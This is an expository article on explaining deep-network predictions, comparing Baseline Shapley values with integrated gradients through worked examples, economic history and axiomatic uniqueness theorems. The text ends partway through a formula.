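# Shapley values and path-based methods for explaining the predictions of deep networks

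## Feature attribution, Shapley values and integrated gradients

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by dividing the model's numerical output among the features of the input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the entries on a loan application. The result, called an attribution, is a list of numbers, one per feature. Each number is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. Engineers use attributions to find out why an image classifier picked a wrong label, and a doctor might use them to see which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis.

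Two families of attribution methods come from the economic problem of how to split a shared bill. Shapley-value methods switch features on one at a time, in every possible order, and average each feature's effect. Path-based methods move the whole input gradually from a reference point to its actual value and add up the network's gradients along the way. The best known path-based method is integrated gradients (IG). The two families can explain the same prediction differently.

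Let $f$ be a single output of a deep network, such as its score for the label "cat", and let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ be the input to explain. Measuring how much each feature contributed requires a comparison. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced integrated gradients (IG), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause. The baseline $x'$ is an input that represents this absence. It is often an all-black image for an image network and a zero embedding for a text network (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the network). The attribution problem is to divide the difference $f(x) - f(x')$ among the $n$ features.

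### Why the gradient is not enough

For a linear model, $f(x) = b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n$, the division is easy: feature $i$ gets $b_i(x_i - x'_i)$. A network has no fixed coefficients, but its gradient gives a slope for each feature, the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes. A natural first attempt is to use the slope at $x$ in place of $b_i$.

Sundararajan and colleagues show how this fails with a network of one feature:

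$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The function $f$ therefore equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and the only feature must account for the whole increase. But the slope at $x = 2$ is 0, so the gradient method gives that feature an attribution of 0. Using the slope at the baseline instead gives 2, because the slope there is 1 and the feature moved by 2, and this is twice the real change in the output.

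Slopes can also give misleading attributions where a function is not flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives the example of a firm that buys a good abroad. Its spending is the amount bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. Multiplying each input's change by its slope at the final values attributes 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate. These attributions add up to 130.5, but spending rose by only 86.

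Both examples use the slope at one point to estimate a change over a long distance. Path methods fix this by adding up slopes along the whole distance. Shapley methods compare the network's outputs at different inputs instead of using slopes.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies players who can form groups, or coalitions, and earn something jointly. A function $v(S)$ gives the amount that coalition $S$ can earn. When players join a coalition one by one, each newcomer changes the total by some amount. A player's Shapley value is the average of that change over all $n!$ orders in which the $n$ players can join.

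To apply this to a network, treat the features as players. The simplest choice of $v$, which Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call Baseline Shapley, runs the network on a hybrid input: features in $S$ keep their values from $x$, and the rest take their values from $x'$. The empty coalition then has the value $f(x')$ and the full one $f(x)$. (Other choices of $v$ fill in the absent features from data, and they can lead to quite different attributions.)

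Many orderings put the same set of features ahead of feature $i$, so one can group them and sum over coalitions instead:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange those members and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange the features that follow $i$.

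The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the product $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ as a running example, with $x = (1,1)$ and $x' = (0,0)$. The output is 0 at both hybrid inputs, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Whichever feature joins first therefore adds 0, and the other then adds 1, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/2. The coalition formula gives the same answer. For feature 1, the coalitions are the empty set and $\{2\}$, each with weight 1/2, so $\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(1-0) = \tfrac12$.

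### Path methods and integrated gradients

A path method needs a route $\gamma(t)$ through the space of inputs, starting at $\gamma(0) = x'$ and ending at $\gamma(1) = x$. The attribution to feature $i$ is

$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\;\gamma_i'(t)\,dt.$$

At each moment this takes the slope of $f$ in feature $i$, multiplies it by the speed at which feature $i$ is moving, and adds the result to the feature's account. IG is the path method for the straight line, on which every feature moves from its baseline value to its actual value at a constant speed:

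$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)\,dt.$$

For the earlier function that flattens at 1, the input on the path from 0 to 2 is $2t$ at time $t$, so the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral of the slope is therefore 1/2. IG multiplies this by the feature's change of 2 and gives the feature an attribution of 1, which equals the whole change in the function's output.

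For the product $x_1x_2$, the slope in feature 1 is $x_2$, which equals $t$ on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. IG therefore assigns feature 1 the integral of $t$ from 0 to 1, which is 1/2, and feature 2 gets the same by symmetry. Baseline Shapley gives the same values. The two methods also agree on the firm's spending, assigning about 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, for a total of 86.

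The attribution depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey move the baseline to $(1,0)$ and get the attribution $(0,1)$ for the same product and input, because only the second feature now differs from its baseline.

The attributions also depend on the path. Suppose the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ first raises feature 1 to 1 and then raises feature 2. While feature 1 rises, $x_2$ is 0, so the slope in feature 1 is 0 and its attribution is 0. Feature 2 gets the full 1, as it did above when feature 1 joined the coalition first. Each ordering of the features gives a path like this along the edges of the box with opposite corners $x'$ and $x$, and Baseline Shapley averages the attributions over all $n!$ orderings. IG uses a single path, the diagonal of the same box.

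IG requires the gradient to exist almost everywhere on the path, a condition that matters for real networks. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives $\max(x_1, x_2)$ as a case where this condition fails. The function is not differentiable anywhere on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, so IG is undefined for that path. Baseline Shapley avoids this problem because it doesn't use derivatives.

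### Four axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an empirical way to test whether an attribution is right, but found none that could distinguish a bad attribution method from a misbehaving network or from artifacts of altering the data. They turned to axioms, which are properties that any reasonable attribution should have. Four of these axioms come up throughout the literature.

- Completeness: the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. If the score is 0.1 at the baseline and 0.9 at the input, the shares add up to 0.8.
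- Dummy: a feature on which the function never depends gets zero. If $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2$, then $x_2$ gets 0.
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their attributions. If a feature gets 0.2 in one network and 0.6 in another, it gets 0.4 in the average of the two.
- Symmetry: two features get equal shares if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values and equal baselines. In $\mathrm{Sigmoid}(x_1 + x_2)$, with both features going from 0 to 1, each gets half.

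Baseline Shapley and IG satisfy all four properties. Baseline Shapley satisfies completeness because each ordering leads from $x'$ to $x$ in steps whose changes in output add up to the total change, and averaging over orderings preserves this sum. For IG, each feature's slope times its speed, summed over the features, is the rate at which $f$ changes along the line, and the integral of that rate is the total change. A dummy feature changes nothing when it joins a coalition, and its slope is 0 everywhere, so both methods give it an attribution of 0. Linearity holds because averages, derivatives and integrals are linear.

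Whether a path method satisfies the symmetry axiom depends on the path. On the straight line, two interchangeable features with the same start and end values are equal at every point, so the function has the same slope in each and they receive equal attributions. The edge path above doesn't keep the two features equal, so although it satisfies the other three axioms, it gives $(0,1)$ for a symmetric product.

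So these four axioms cannot decide between Baseline Shapley and IG. Theorems that single out one of them need further axioms.

### From shared costs to neural networks

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in *A value for n-person games* (1953) to put a number on the prospect of having to play a game. He showed that three simple axioms determine this number uniquely. His theory covers games with finitely many players, each of whom is either in a coalition or out of it.

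Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, extended the value to games with infinitely many players, none of whom matters individually; their book on the subject followed in 1974. The straight line used in IG appears in this extension. Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984), in *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems*, explain the construction with a heap of corn of several types. The heap is a continuum of players, and the cost of producing any part of it is that coalition's worth. If the grains are in a random order, those ahead of any given grain are a random sample of the heap, and a random sample of an enormous heap contains the types in almost the same proportions as the whole. The grain therefore nearly always joins a smaller heap with almost the same mix of types, and its contribution is the marginal cost at some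 point on the line from the empty heap to the full one. Averaging the marginal cost along this line gives the IG formula with a baseline of zero.

Economists quickly applied this. Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978), in *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, used it to set rates for Cornell University's telephone service, which was bought in bulk and paid for by many small users. The rates had to be fair and cover all costs. A rival rule, the Shapley–Shubik method, applied the original formula directly, treating each customer's whole demand as one player. Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, worked out which additional axioms lead to each rule. Economists had both methods, and a theory of how they differ, well before anyone applied either to a deep network.

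In 2011, Sun and Sundararajan extended the framework from costs to attribution in general by allowing any starting point, not just zero, and functions that can fall as well as rise, so that a share can be negative. The two methods now in wide use both date from 2017. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, presented SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which brought several existing explanation methods under the Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues presented integrated gradients (IG) the same year and identified it as the Aumann–Shapley method. Baseline Shapley is the Shapley–Shubik method with an arbitrary baseline.

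Baseline Shapley and IG agree on the product $x_1x_2$, but they can differ on other functions. Sun and Sundararajan proved that they agree on a function only if it is a sum of products in which no feature appears twice, plus terms that involve one feature each. For example, they differ on $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1^2x_2$ with the same baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. Changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so Baseline Shapley still gives 1/2 to each. IG gives 2/3 to the first and 1/3 to the second.

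Sundararajan and Najmi describe how to get from one answer to the other by cutting each feature's change into $m$ equal steps, treating every step as a separate player, and computing ordinary Shapley values. For this function, the steps of $x_1$ together receive $(4m-1)/(6m)$, which is 1/2 when $m = 1$, 7/12 when $m = 2$ and 0.65 when $m = 10$, and approaches 2/3 as the steps shrink. The same convergence holds for smooth functions generally. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) relies on a result of this type to explain networks whose inputs are functions sampled on a grid, where the attribution should not depend on how fine the grid is.

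The dispute over the two methods is therefore about which extension of Shapley's idea suits continuous inputs. A player in the 1953 theory is either in or out, while a pixel can have any brightness between black and its actual value. Baseline Shapley depends only on the network's outputs for images in which each pixel is either black or at its actual value. IG depends on how the network behaves as all the pixels brighten together, so the network's outputs for images with half the pixels blacked out do not affect the result.

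## How the two methods divide credit on simple functions

With two features, a rectangle is enough to show where the methods part ways. Put the baseline $x'$ at the bottom-left corner and the input $x$ at the top-right, so that feature 1 increases to the right and feature 2 increases upward. The other two corners are the hybrid inputs. If feature 1 joins first, the input moves along the bottom edge; if it joins second, the input moves along the top edge. The Baseline Shapley value of feature 1 is the average change in output along these two edges:

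$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[f(x_1, x'_2) - f(x'_1, x'_2)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[f(x_1, x_2) - f(x'_1, x_2)\bigr].$$

IG follows the diagonal instead.

With $n$ features, the rectangle becomes a box with $2^n$ corners and $n!$ routes along its edges, so three features give 8 corners and 6 routes. Two functions that agree at every corner have the same Baseline Shapley values, even if they differ inside the box. Their IG attributions can still differ, because IG follows the diagonal, which runs through the inside of the box.

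### From the edges to the diagonal

The same picture explains why Baseline Shapley, applied to small steps of each feature, converges to IG. Take two features, cut each one's change into 100 steps, and shuffle the 200 steps like a deck of cards. Halfway through the deck, about 50 of each feature's steps have come up, so the input is near the middle of the box. It is rarely exactly there. The typical deviation is about 3.5 steps, or 3.5% of the feature's range, and with 10,000 steps per feature it falls to 0.35%. In general, with $m$ steps for each of $n$ features, the typical deviation after a fraction $t$ of the deck is close to

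$$\sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)(1-1/n)}{m}}$$

of the feature's range. Sun and Sundararajan describe this as a random walk on a fine grid inside the box. As the grid gets finer, the walks crowd around the diagonal.

Each step of feature $i$ has length $(x_i - x'_i)/m$, so it changes the output by roughly that length times the slope in feature $i$. On average, the feature's $m$ steps are spread evenly through the shuffled order, so their contributions add up to $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the average slope along the diagonal, which is the IG formula. This works for smooth functions because the slope just beside the diagonal is almost the same as the slope on it.

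### The smaller of two numbers

Sundararajan and colleagues compare the methods on $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. IG follows the straight line from baseline to input, through the points $(t, 3t)$. Feature 1 is smaller all along this path, so the slope is 1 in feature 1 and 0 in feature 2, and IG assigns them 1 and 0. Baseline Shapley averages over the two orders in which the features can change from their baseline values to their input values. The function is 0 at both $(1,0)$ and $(0,3)$, so whichever feature changes second gets the whole increase, and each receives 1/2 on average.

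Dividing each feature's change into smaller steps moves the Shapley result toward the path-based one. Feature 2 receives 1/2 with one step per feature, 1/3 with two and 1/4 with three, and its share tends to 0 as the steps shrink.

Both answers make sense. Suppose a workshop has 1 bicycle frame and 3 pairs of wheels, so it can build one bicycle. IG credits the frame, because the workshop is short of frames. Baseline Shapley credits the frame and the wheels equally, because the workshop can build nothing if it loses either. Even when proposing IG, Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective". Sundararajan and Najmi, who use the input $(5,1)$ for the same function, didn't find either interpretation obviously superior.

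The methods also divide credit differently for the maximum of two numbers. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at $(3,1)$, IG gives 3 and 0. Baseline Shapley gives 2.5 and 0.5, since in one of the two orders feature 2 joins first and raises the output from 0 to 1. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) note in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* that this function arises naturally in networks built from ReLU units. It can be written as $\max(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$.

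### The cube of a sum

Sundararajan and Najmi's other example is $(x_1+x_2)^3$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(5,1)$. The output rises from 0 to 216. The slope in each feature is $3(x_1+x_2)^2$, which averages 36 along the straight line from the baseline to the input. IG multiplies this average by each feature's change, giving $5 \times 36 = 180$ for $x_1$ and $1 \times 36 = 36$ for $x_2$.

Baseline Shapley needs the two hybrid outputs, $5^3 = 125$ and $1^3 = 1$. Feature 1 adds 125 if it joins first and $216 - 1 = 215$ if it joins second, for an average of 170. Feature 2 adds 1 if it joins first and $216 - 125 = 91$ if it joins second, for an average of 46.

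IG has the better case here, at least if the two features are the same kind of thing. They could be dollars that two people put into one investment whose return depends only on the total. IG gives both people 36 per dollar. Baseline Shapley gives 34 per dollar to the person who put in five and 46 to the person who put in one. Sundararajan and Najmi judge the IG result "a bit more principled", and one of the axioms that single out IG requires proportional shares in cases like this.

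### Products of powers

A general rule lies behind these numbers, and products of powers bring it out. Let $f(x) = x_1^{k_1} \cdots x_n^{k_n}$, where every exponent is at least 1 and the exponents add up to $K$, and let the baseline be zero. At the point $tx$ on the diagonal, the slope in feature $i$ times $x_i$ equals $k_i t^{K-1} f(x)$. Integrating over $t$ gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \frac{k_i}{K}\, f(x),$$

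so each feature's share is proportional to its exponent. Baseline Shapley gives every feature $f(x)/n$. The output stays at zero until the last feature joins, the last feature gets everything, and each feature comes last in one order out of $n$.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an extreme example, a product in which one feature has exponent 100 and the other has exponent 1. Each feature is 2 above its baseline, so the output is $2^{101}$. Baseline Shapley splits this equally, while IG gives 100/101 to the first feature and 1/101 to the second. They call the equal split naive, given that the first feature supplies 100 of the 101 factors of 2.

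Because both methods are linear, the rules extend to any sum of such products. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) uses this to describe both methods through the Taylor expansion, which writes a smooth function as a sum of products of powers. Both methods give a term that contains a single feature entirely to that feature, so they can differ only on terms that mix features. One of the paper's examples is the sum of the six terms in the first column below. At the input $(1,1,1)$, with baseline zero, every term equals 1, and the two rules divide the total of 6 as follows.

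| Term | IG: shares of $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | Baseline Shapley: shares of $x_1, x_2, x_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| $x_2^2$ | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| $x_3^3$ | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| $x_1^2x_2$ | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| $x_1x_2x_3^2$ | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Total | 2.42, 2.08, 1.50 | 2.33, 2.33, 1.33 |

The cube $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ can be divided term by term in the same way. At $(5,1)$, its expansion $x_1^3 + 3x_1^2x_2 + 3x_1x_2^2 + x_2^3$ equals $125 + 75 + 15 + 1$. Both methods assign the 125 to feature 1 and the 1 to feature 2. Baseline Shapley splits the remaining 90 equally, so feature 1 receives 170 in total. IG gives feature 1 50 of the 75 and 5 of the 15, and feature 2 the other 25 and 10, so feature 1 receives 180.

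*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) extends the exponent rule to Expected Gradients, a variant of IG that averages over many baselines. Each baseline has its own expansion, and the final attribution is the average of the resulting shares. These analyses all rely on Taylor expansions, which don't exist at the kinks of a ReLU network. Deng and colleagues suggest analyzing a network with softplus units, which are smooth approximations of ReLU, instead.

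### When the methods agree

The exponent rule implies that the two methods agree when $f$ is additive, meaning a sum of functions of one feature each. There are then no mixed terms to divide, so each feature gets the change in its own function, even if that function is nonlinear. The methods also agree on any mixed term in which every feature has exponent 1, because dividing credit in proportion to the exponents is then the same as dividing it equally. They can differ only when a feature enters an interaction nonlinearly.

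There is another way to see why exponents of 1 are harmless. A function with no exponent above 1, called multilinear, is fixed throughout the box by its values at the corners, so the diagonal holds no information that the corners lack. More precisely, the output at a point a fraction $t$ of the way along the diagonal equals the average output at a random corner, where each feature is present with probability $t$. The slope in feature $i$, times its change, is then the average amount that $i$ adds to a random coalition of the others. A particular coalition of size $s$ comes up with probability $t^s(1-t)^{n-1-s}$, and

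$$\int_0^1 t^s(1-t)^{n-1-s}\,dt = \frac{s!\,(n-1-s)!}{n!},$$

which is exactly the coalition's weight in the Shapley formula. Feng and colleagues use this integral to prove that the methods agree on a plain product of all the features. Sun and Sundararajan found something more general, which surprised them: on a multilinear function, every path method gives the same answer as some weighted average over orderings.

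Their proof that the methods agree only on sums of multilinear and additive functions concerns agreement for every baseline and every input. For a particular baseline, the methods can agree on other functions by coincidence. On $x_1^2x_2^2$ with baseline zero, for example, both methods give equal shares because the exponents are equal. But with baseline $(1,0)$ and input $(2,1)$, Baseline Shapley gives 1.5 to $x_1$ and 2.5 to $x_2$, while IG gives about 1.17 and 2.83.

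Feng and colleagues also work out both attributions for $x_1x_2^2$ with an arbitrary baseline. Subtracting one formula from the other leaves a simple gap. For feature 1, Baseline Shapley exceeds IG by

$$\tfrac16\,(x_1 - x'_1)(x_2 - x'_2)^2,$$

and for feature 2 it falls short by the same amount. The gap depends only on how far the features moved. Halving both distances makes it eight times smaller, so a baseline close to the input leaves little to disagree about.

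The two methods give the same attributions for many ordinary statistical models, including linear regressions, additive models with curved effects, and models that add plain products of different features. They generally differ for neural networks, because even a single ReLU applied to a sum of features creates a nonlinear interaction. Feng and colleagues saw in simulations that a ReLU network can introduce small differences even when the relationship in the data is additive.

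### Ties and sudden jumps

IG also has a weakness on the minimum function, where a small change in the input can switch which feature gets the credit. With the baseline at $(0,0)$, IG gives all the credit to the smaller feature, so moving the input from $(1, 1.01)$ to $(1, 0.99)$ changes its attributions from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 0.99)$. Baseline Shapley's attributions change only from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0.495, 0.495)$.

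IG is undefined at exactly $(1,1)$, as it is for the maximum, because the whole diagonal lies on the kink where the two features are equal. Software still returns an answer, because it usually treats the slope of ReLU at 0 as 0, but that answer depends on how the function is coded. Feature 2 gets all the credit at the tie if the code computes the maximum as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+x_2$, while feature 1 gets it all if the code uses the equivalent $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)+x_1$.

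*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) describes this weakness in terms of Lipschitz continuity. An attribution method is Lipschitz in the input if, for some constant $C$, moving the input by a distance $d$ never changes the attribution by more than $Cd$. The paper shows that IG can fail this condition for networks with ReLU or max units, using the example $|x_1 - x_2|$ with baseline $(0,0)$. IG gives feature 1 an attribution of $-1$ at $(1, 1.01)$ and $+1$ at $(1, 0.99)$, though the output is 0.01 at both inputs. The difference in attribution remains 2 as $x_2$ approaches 1 from either side, so no constant $C$ works. Baseline Shapley gives the two features attributions of $(0, 0.01)$ at the first input and $(0.01, 0)$ at the second.

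Lundstrom and colleagues also prove a positive result for functions without kinks. Suppose that the slope in feature $i$ never exceeds $M$ in size, that the gradient is itself Lipschitz with constant $L$, and that feature $i$ ranges from $a_i$ to $b_i$. Then the IG attribution of feature $i$ is Lipschitz with a constant of at most

$$M + \frac{|b_i - a_i|}{2}\,L.$$

The two terms come from two changes that occur when the input moves by $d$. The feature's distance from the baseline changes by at most $d$, which accounts for $M$. The path also moves, by $td$ at time $t$, so the slope changes by at most $Ltd$. This bound averages $Ld/2$ over the path, and IG multiplies it by the feature's distance from the baseline.

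Replacing ReLU with softplus makes the bound apply but adds little stability. The more closely softplus approximates ReLU, the faster its slope changes near 0, and the larger $L$ becomes. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that the IG attributions of the smoothed network converge to those of the original, as long as the path does not run along a kink. So near a tie, the attributions of a sharp softplus network change very steeply instead of jumping.

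Baseline Shapley avoids the problem because it is a weighted sum of the network's outputs at corners. When the input changes, no corner moves farther than the input does. If the network's output is Lipschitz with constant $C$, each Baseline Shapley value is therefore Lipschitz with constant at most $2C$. ReLU networks always have such a constant, though it can be large.

The jump in the minimum example requires a baseline on the kink, so that a whole path can run along it. With the baseline at $(0, 0.5)$, moving the input from $(1, 1.01)$ to $(1, 0.99)$ changes the attributions only from $(1, 0)$ to about $(0.98, 0.01)$, because the path now crosses the kink at a single point. A black image, which is a zero baseline, can therefore be a bad choice. In a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that each unit adds to its weighted inputs), all the kinks meet at the zero input, and the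 gradient is constant along any straight line out from zero. With a zero baseline, IG's attribution to $x_i$ is then $x_i$ times the slope with respect to $x_i$ at $x$, and it jumps wherever the gradient does. With bias terms, most kinks will not pass through the baseline, and the problem is milder.

### Arguments for each split

Some advocates of the Shapley value treat IG as a fast approximation to it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, call the diagonal a "shortcut" and argue that it may give inaccurate attributions to individual features, even though the total is right. They propose running IG from many hybrid inputs and averaging the results, which brought the attributions close to Shapley values in a simulated maze. But they judge accuracy by closeness to the Shapley values without showing that those values are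 correct, and on the cube of a sum it is hard to see why they would be.

The argument for Baseline Shapley is stronger when a feature has no intermediate values. If $x_1$ is 1 for loan applicants with a degree and 0 for those without, then $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^{100}x_2$ give the same output for every possible applicant. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, Baseline Shapley gives the degree a share of 1/2 for both functions. IG gives it 1/2 for $x_1x_2$ but 100/101 for $x_1^{100}x_2$, because it uses slopes at values of $x_1$ between 0 and 1, which no applicant can have.

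The argument favors IG instead if $x_1$ is the brightness of a pixel. At 90% brightness, $x_1^{100}$ is less than 0.00003, so the two functions behave very differently on real images. But Baseline Shapley gives both the same attributions because they agree at the corners. Someone who wants to know how the output built up as the image brightened would want IG's attributions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, who argue for IG, doubt that a single best attribution method exists.

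Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo found that the differences between the two methods were not very large in simulations on tabular data, so they recommend Baseline Shapley, which applies to more models. It also works on decision trees, whose outputs change in steps and have no useful gradient.

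## The axioms and what they prove

A uniqueness theorem proves that only one attribution method satisfies a given set of axioms, so anyone who accepts the axioms must accept the method. Researchers have published such theorems for SHAP, Baseline Shapley and IG. These methods disagree, so at most one can be the only reasonable choice, and choosing between them requires examining the theorems' premises. Several of the theorems were false as first stated.

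### SHAP's uniqueness claim

Lundberg and Lee justified SHAP by three properties. Local accuracy is another name for completeness. Missingness requires that a feature missing from the input get zero attribution. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as it did before, the feature's attribution must not fall. Lundberg and Lee claimed that only the Shapley value has all three properties. An older theorem by the economist Peyton Young also assumed symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee considered redundant.

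Sundararajan and Najmi show that the Shapley value is not the only attribution method that satisfies local accuracy and consistency. For example, suppose $f = x_1x_2x_3$, every feature of the input equals 1, and each feature is almost always 0 in the data. One method adds the features in the fixed order 1, 2, 3 and credits each with the change it makes. The output stays near 0 until feature 3 is added, so the attribution is approximately $(0, 0, 1)$, while the Shapley value gives each feature about 1/3. The fixed-order method satisfies local accuracy because the three changes add up to the total. It also satisfies consistency because each feature's attribution is its contribution to one particular coalition, which cannot fall if none of the feature's contributions fall. Any weighted average over orderings satisfies both axioms for the same reasons.

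The theorem holds once symmetry is added back, and few people would object to symmetry. A bigger problem is that the theorem applies only after someone has chosen the value function $v$, which defines the model's output for each coalition of features. Filling in absent features from a fixed baseline, from random rows of data, or from data that agree with the features present gives three different value functions, each with its own unique Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi say this makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". That is a little harsh, since the theorem does rule out other ways of dividing a given $v$, but it doesn't help users decide which Shapley values to compute.

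The axioms apply to the value function $v$, not to the network. If $v$ fills in absent features from correlated data, a feature that the network ignores can still change $v$, so the dummy axiom does not guarantee that its attribution is zero.

### The claim that only path methods qualify

When Sundararajan and colleagues introduced IG, they made the broader claim that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. Implementation invariance requires equal attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. Training can produce different weights that give identical outputs, and it would be odd if the explanation changed with them. Some methods that work backward through the layers violate this axiom, including DeepSHAP, which applies the Shapley value one layer at a time. Baseline Shapley and IG satisfy it because they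 depend only on the function the network computes.

The claim has to cover averages over several paths, because Baseline Shapley satisfies all four axioms and is an average over $n!$ paths. With averages included, the claim is plausible, and part of it is easy to prove. Suppose two functions have the same slope in feature $i$ everywhere. Their difference doesn't depend on feature $i$, so $i$ gets zero attribution for the difference by the dummy axiom, and therefore the same attribution in both functions by linearity. As Lundstrom and colleagues point out, this means a feature's attribution can depend on the function only through the slope in that feature.

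For the rest of the proof, Sundararajan and colleagues cited a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman on cost sharing. Friedman assumed that the baseline is zero, that costs are smooth and never fall when somebody demands more, and that nobody's share is negative. These assumptions are sensible for cost sharing, but a network's score for "cat" can fall when a pixel gets brighter, and completeness then requires some negative attributions.

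Lundstrom and colleagues use this gap to refute the claim. For $f = x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,0)$, one possible path goes up to $(0,1)$, across to $(1,1)$ and down to $(1,0)$. On the way across, $x_2$ is 1, so feature 1 receives 1. On the way down, $x_1$ is 1, so feature 2 receives $-1$. The attribution is $(1, -1)$. This method satisfies all four axioms, but it gives feature 2 a negative attribution even though its value is the same in the baseline and the input, and the function never decreases as either feature increases. A monotone path, on which no feature reverses direction, can only run along the bottom edge, where both attributions are 0, so no average over monotone paths gives $(1, -1)$.

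Lundstrom and colleagues also give a worse example, in which the path circles the box clockwise $k$ times before following the diagonal to $(1,1)$. Each lap adds 1 to feature 1's attribution and subtracts 1 from feature 2's, which gives $(0.5 + k,\ 0.5 - k)$. The four axioms therefore allow an attribution of $(1000.5, -999.5)$ for an output of 1 when $k = 1000$.

Their repair is an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It applies when the output never falls as the features move from their baseline values to their actual ones, whatever monotone path they take. In that case, no feature may get a negative attribution. With this axiom added to completeness, linearity and dummy, the only methods left are averages over monotone paths. (Implementation invariance comes for free when an attribution method is defined as acting on functions.)

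The proof uses linearity to express a network in terms of functions that Friedman's theorem covers. After shifting and flipping the features so that each one rises from zero, it adds a linear function steep enough to make the total non-decreasing. For example, $x_1x_2 - 2x_1$ falls as $x_1$ rises, but adding $2x_1$ gives $x_1x_2$, which is non-decreasing on the unit box. Friedman's theorem applies to $x_1x_2$ and $2x_1$ separately, and subtracting the attributions for $2x_1$ from those for $x_1x_2$ gives the attributions for the original function. Lundstrom and colleagues extend the result to networks with ReLU and max units, as long as the paths don't run along kinks. They leave open whether the original four axioms allow any methods besides averages over paths of some kind.

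Non-decreasing positivity seems right for input features, because if moving toward the actual input never lowers the output, there is no decrease to attribute to any feature. It is less obvious for hidden units. As an image brightens steadily from black, a hidden unit's activation can rise and then fall. Conductance, an extension of IG to hidden units, sums gradients along this kind of path, which need not be monotone in the hidden layer.

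### Symmetry and the straight line

The repaired theorem allows both Baseline Shapley and IG, along with infinitely many other averages over paths. Sundararajan and colleagues tried to narrow this down by proving that IG is the only single-path method that satisfies symmetry. Baseline Shapley also satisfies symmetry, but it uses many paths. They objected to using many paths because it takes a lot of computation and runs the network on strange hybrid inputs. These are serious practical objections, but they are not part of the theorem.

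Lerma and Lucas (2021) show in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that symmetry is not enough, even with one path. They use a picture to illustrate what symmetry does achieve. For $x_1x_2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, feature 1's attribution is the area under the path and feature 2's is the area above it. A path that bulges to only one side of the diagonal divides the square unequally. A path that bulges to both sides can divide it equally, but it will give the two features unequal attributions for another symmetric function, chosen to change only where the first bulge is. So whenever two features have equal baselines and equal values, a monotone path that preserves symmetry must keep them equal all the way.

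When the values differ, symmetry requires nothing. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simple example of a path that takes advantage of this:

$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\,t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}.$$

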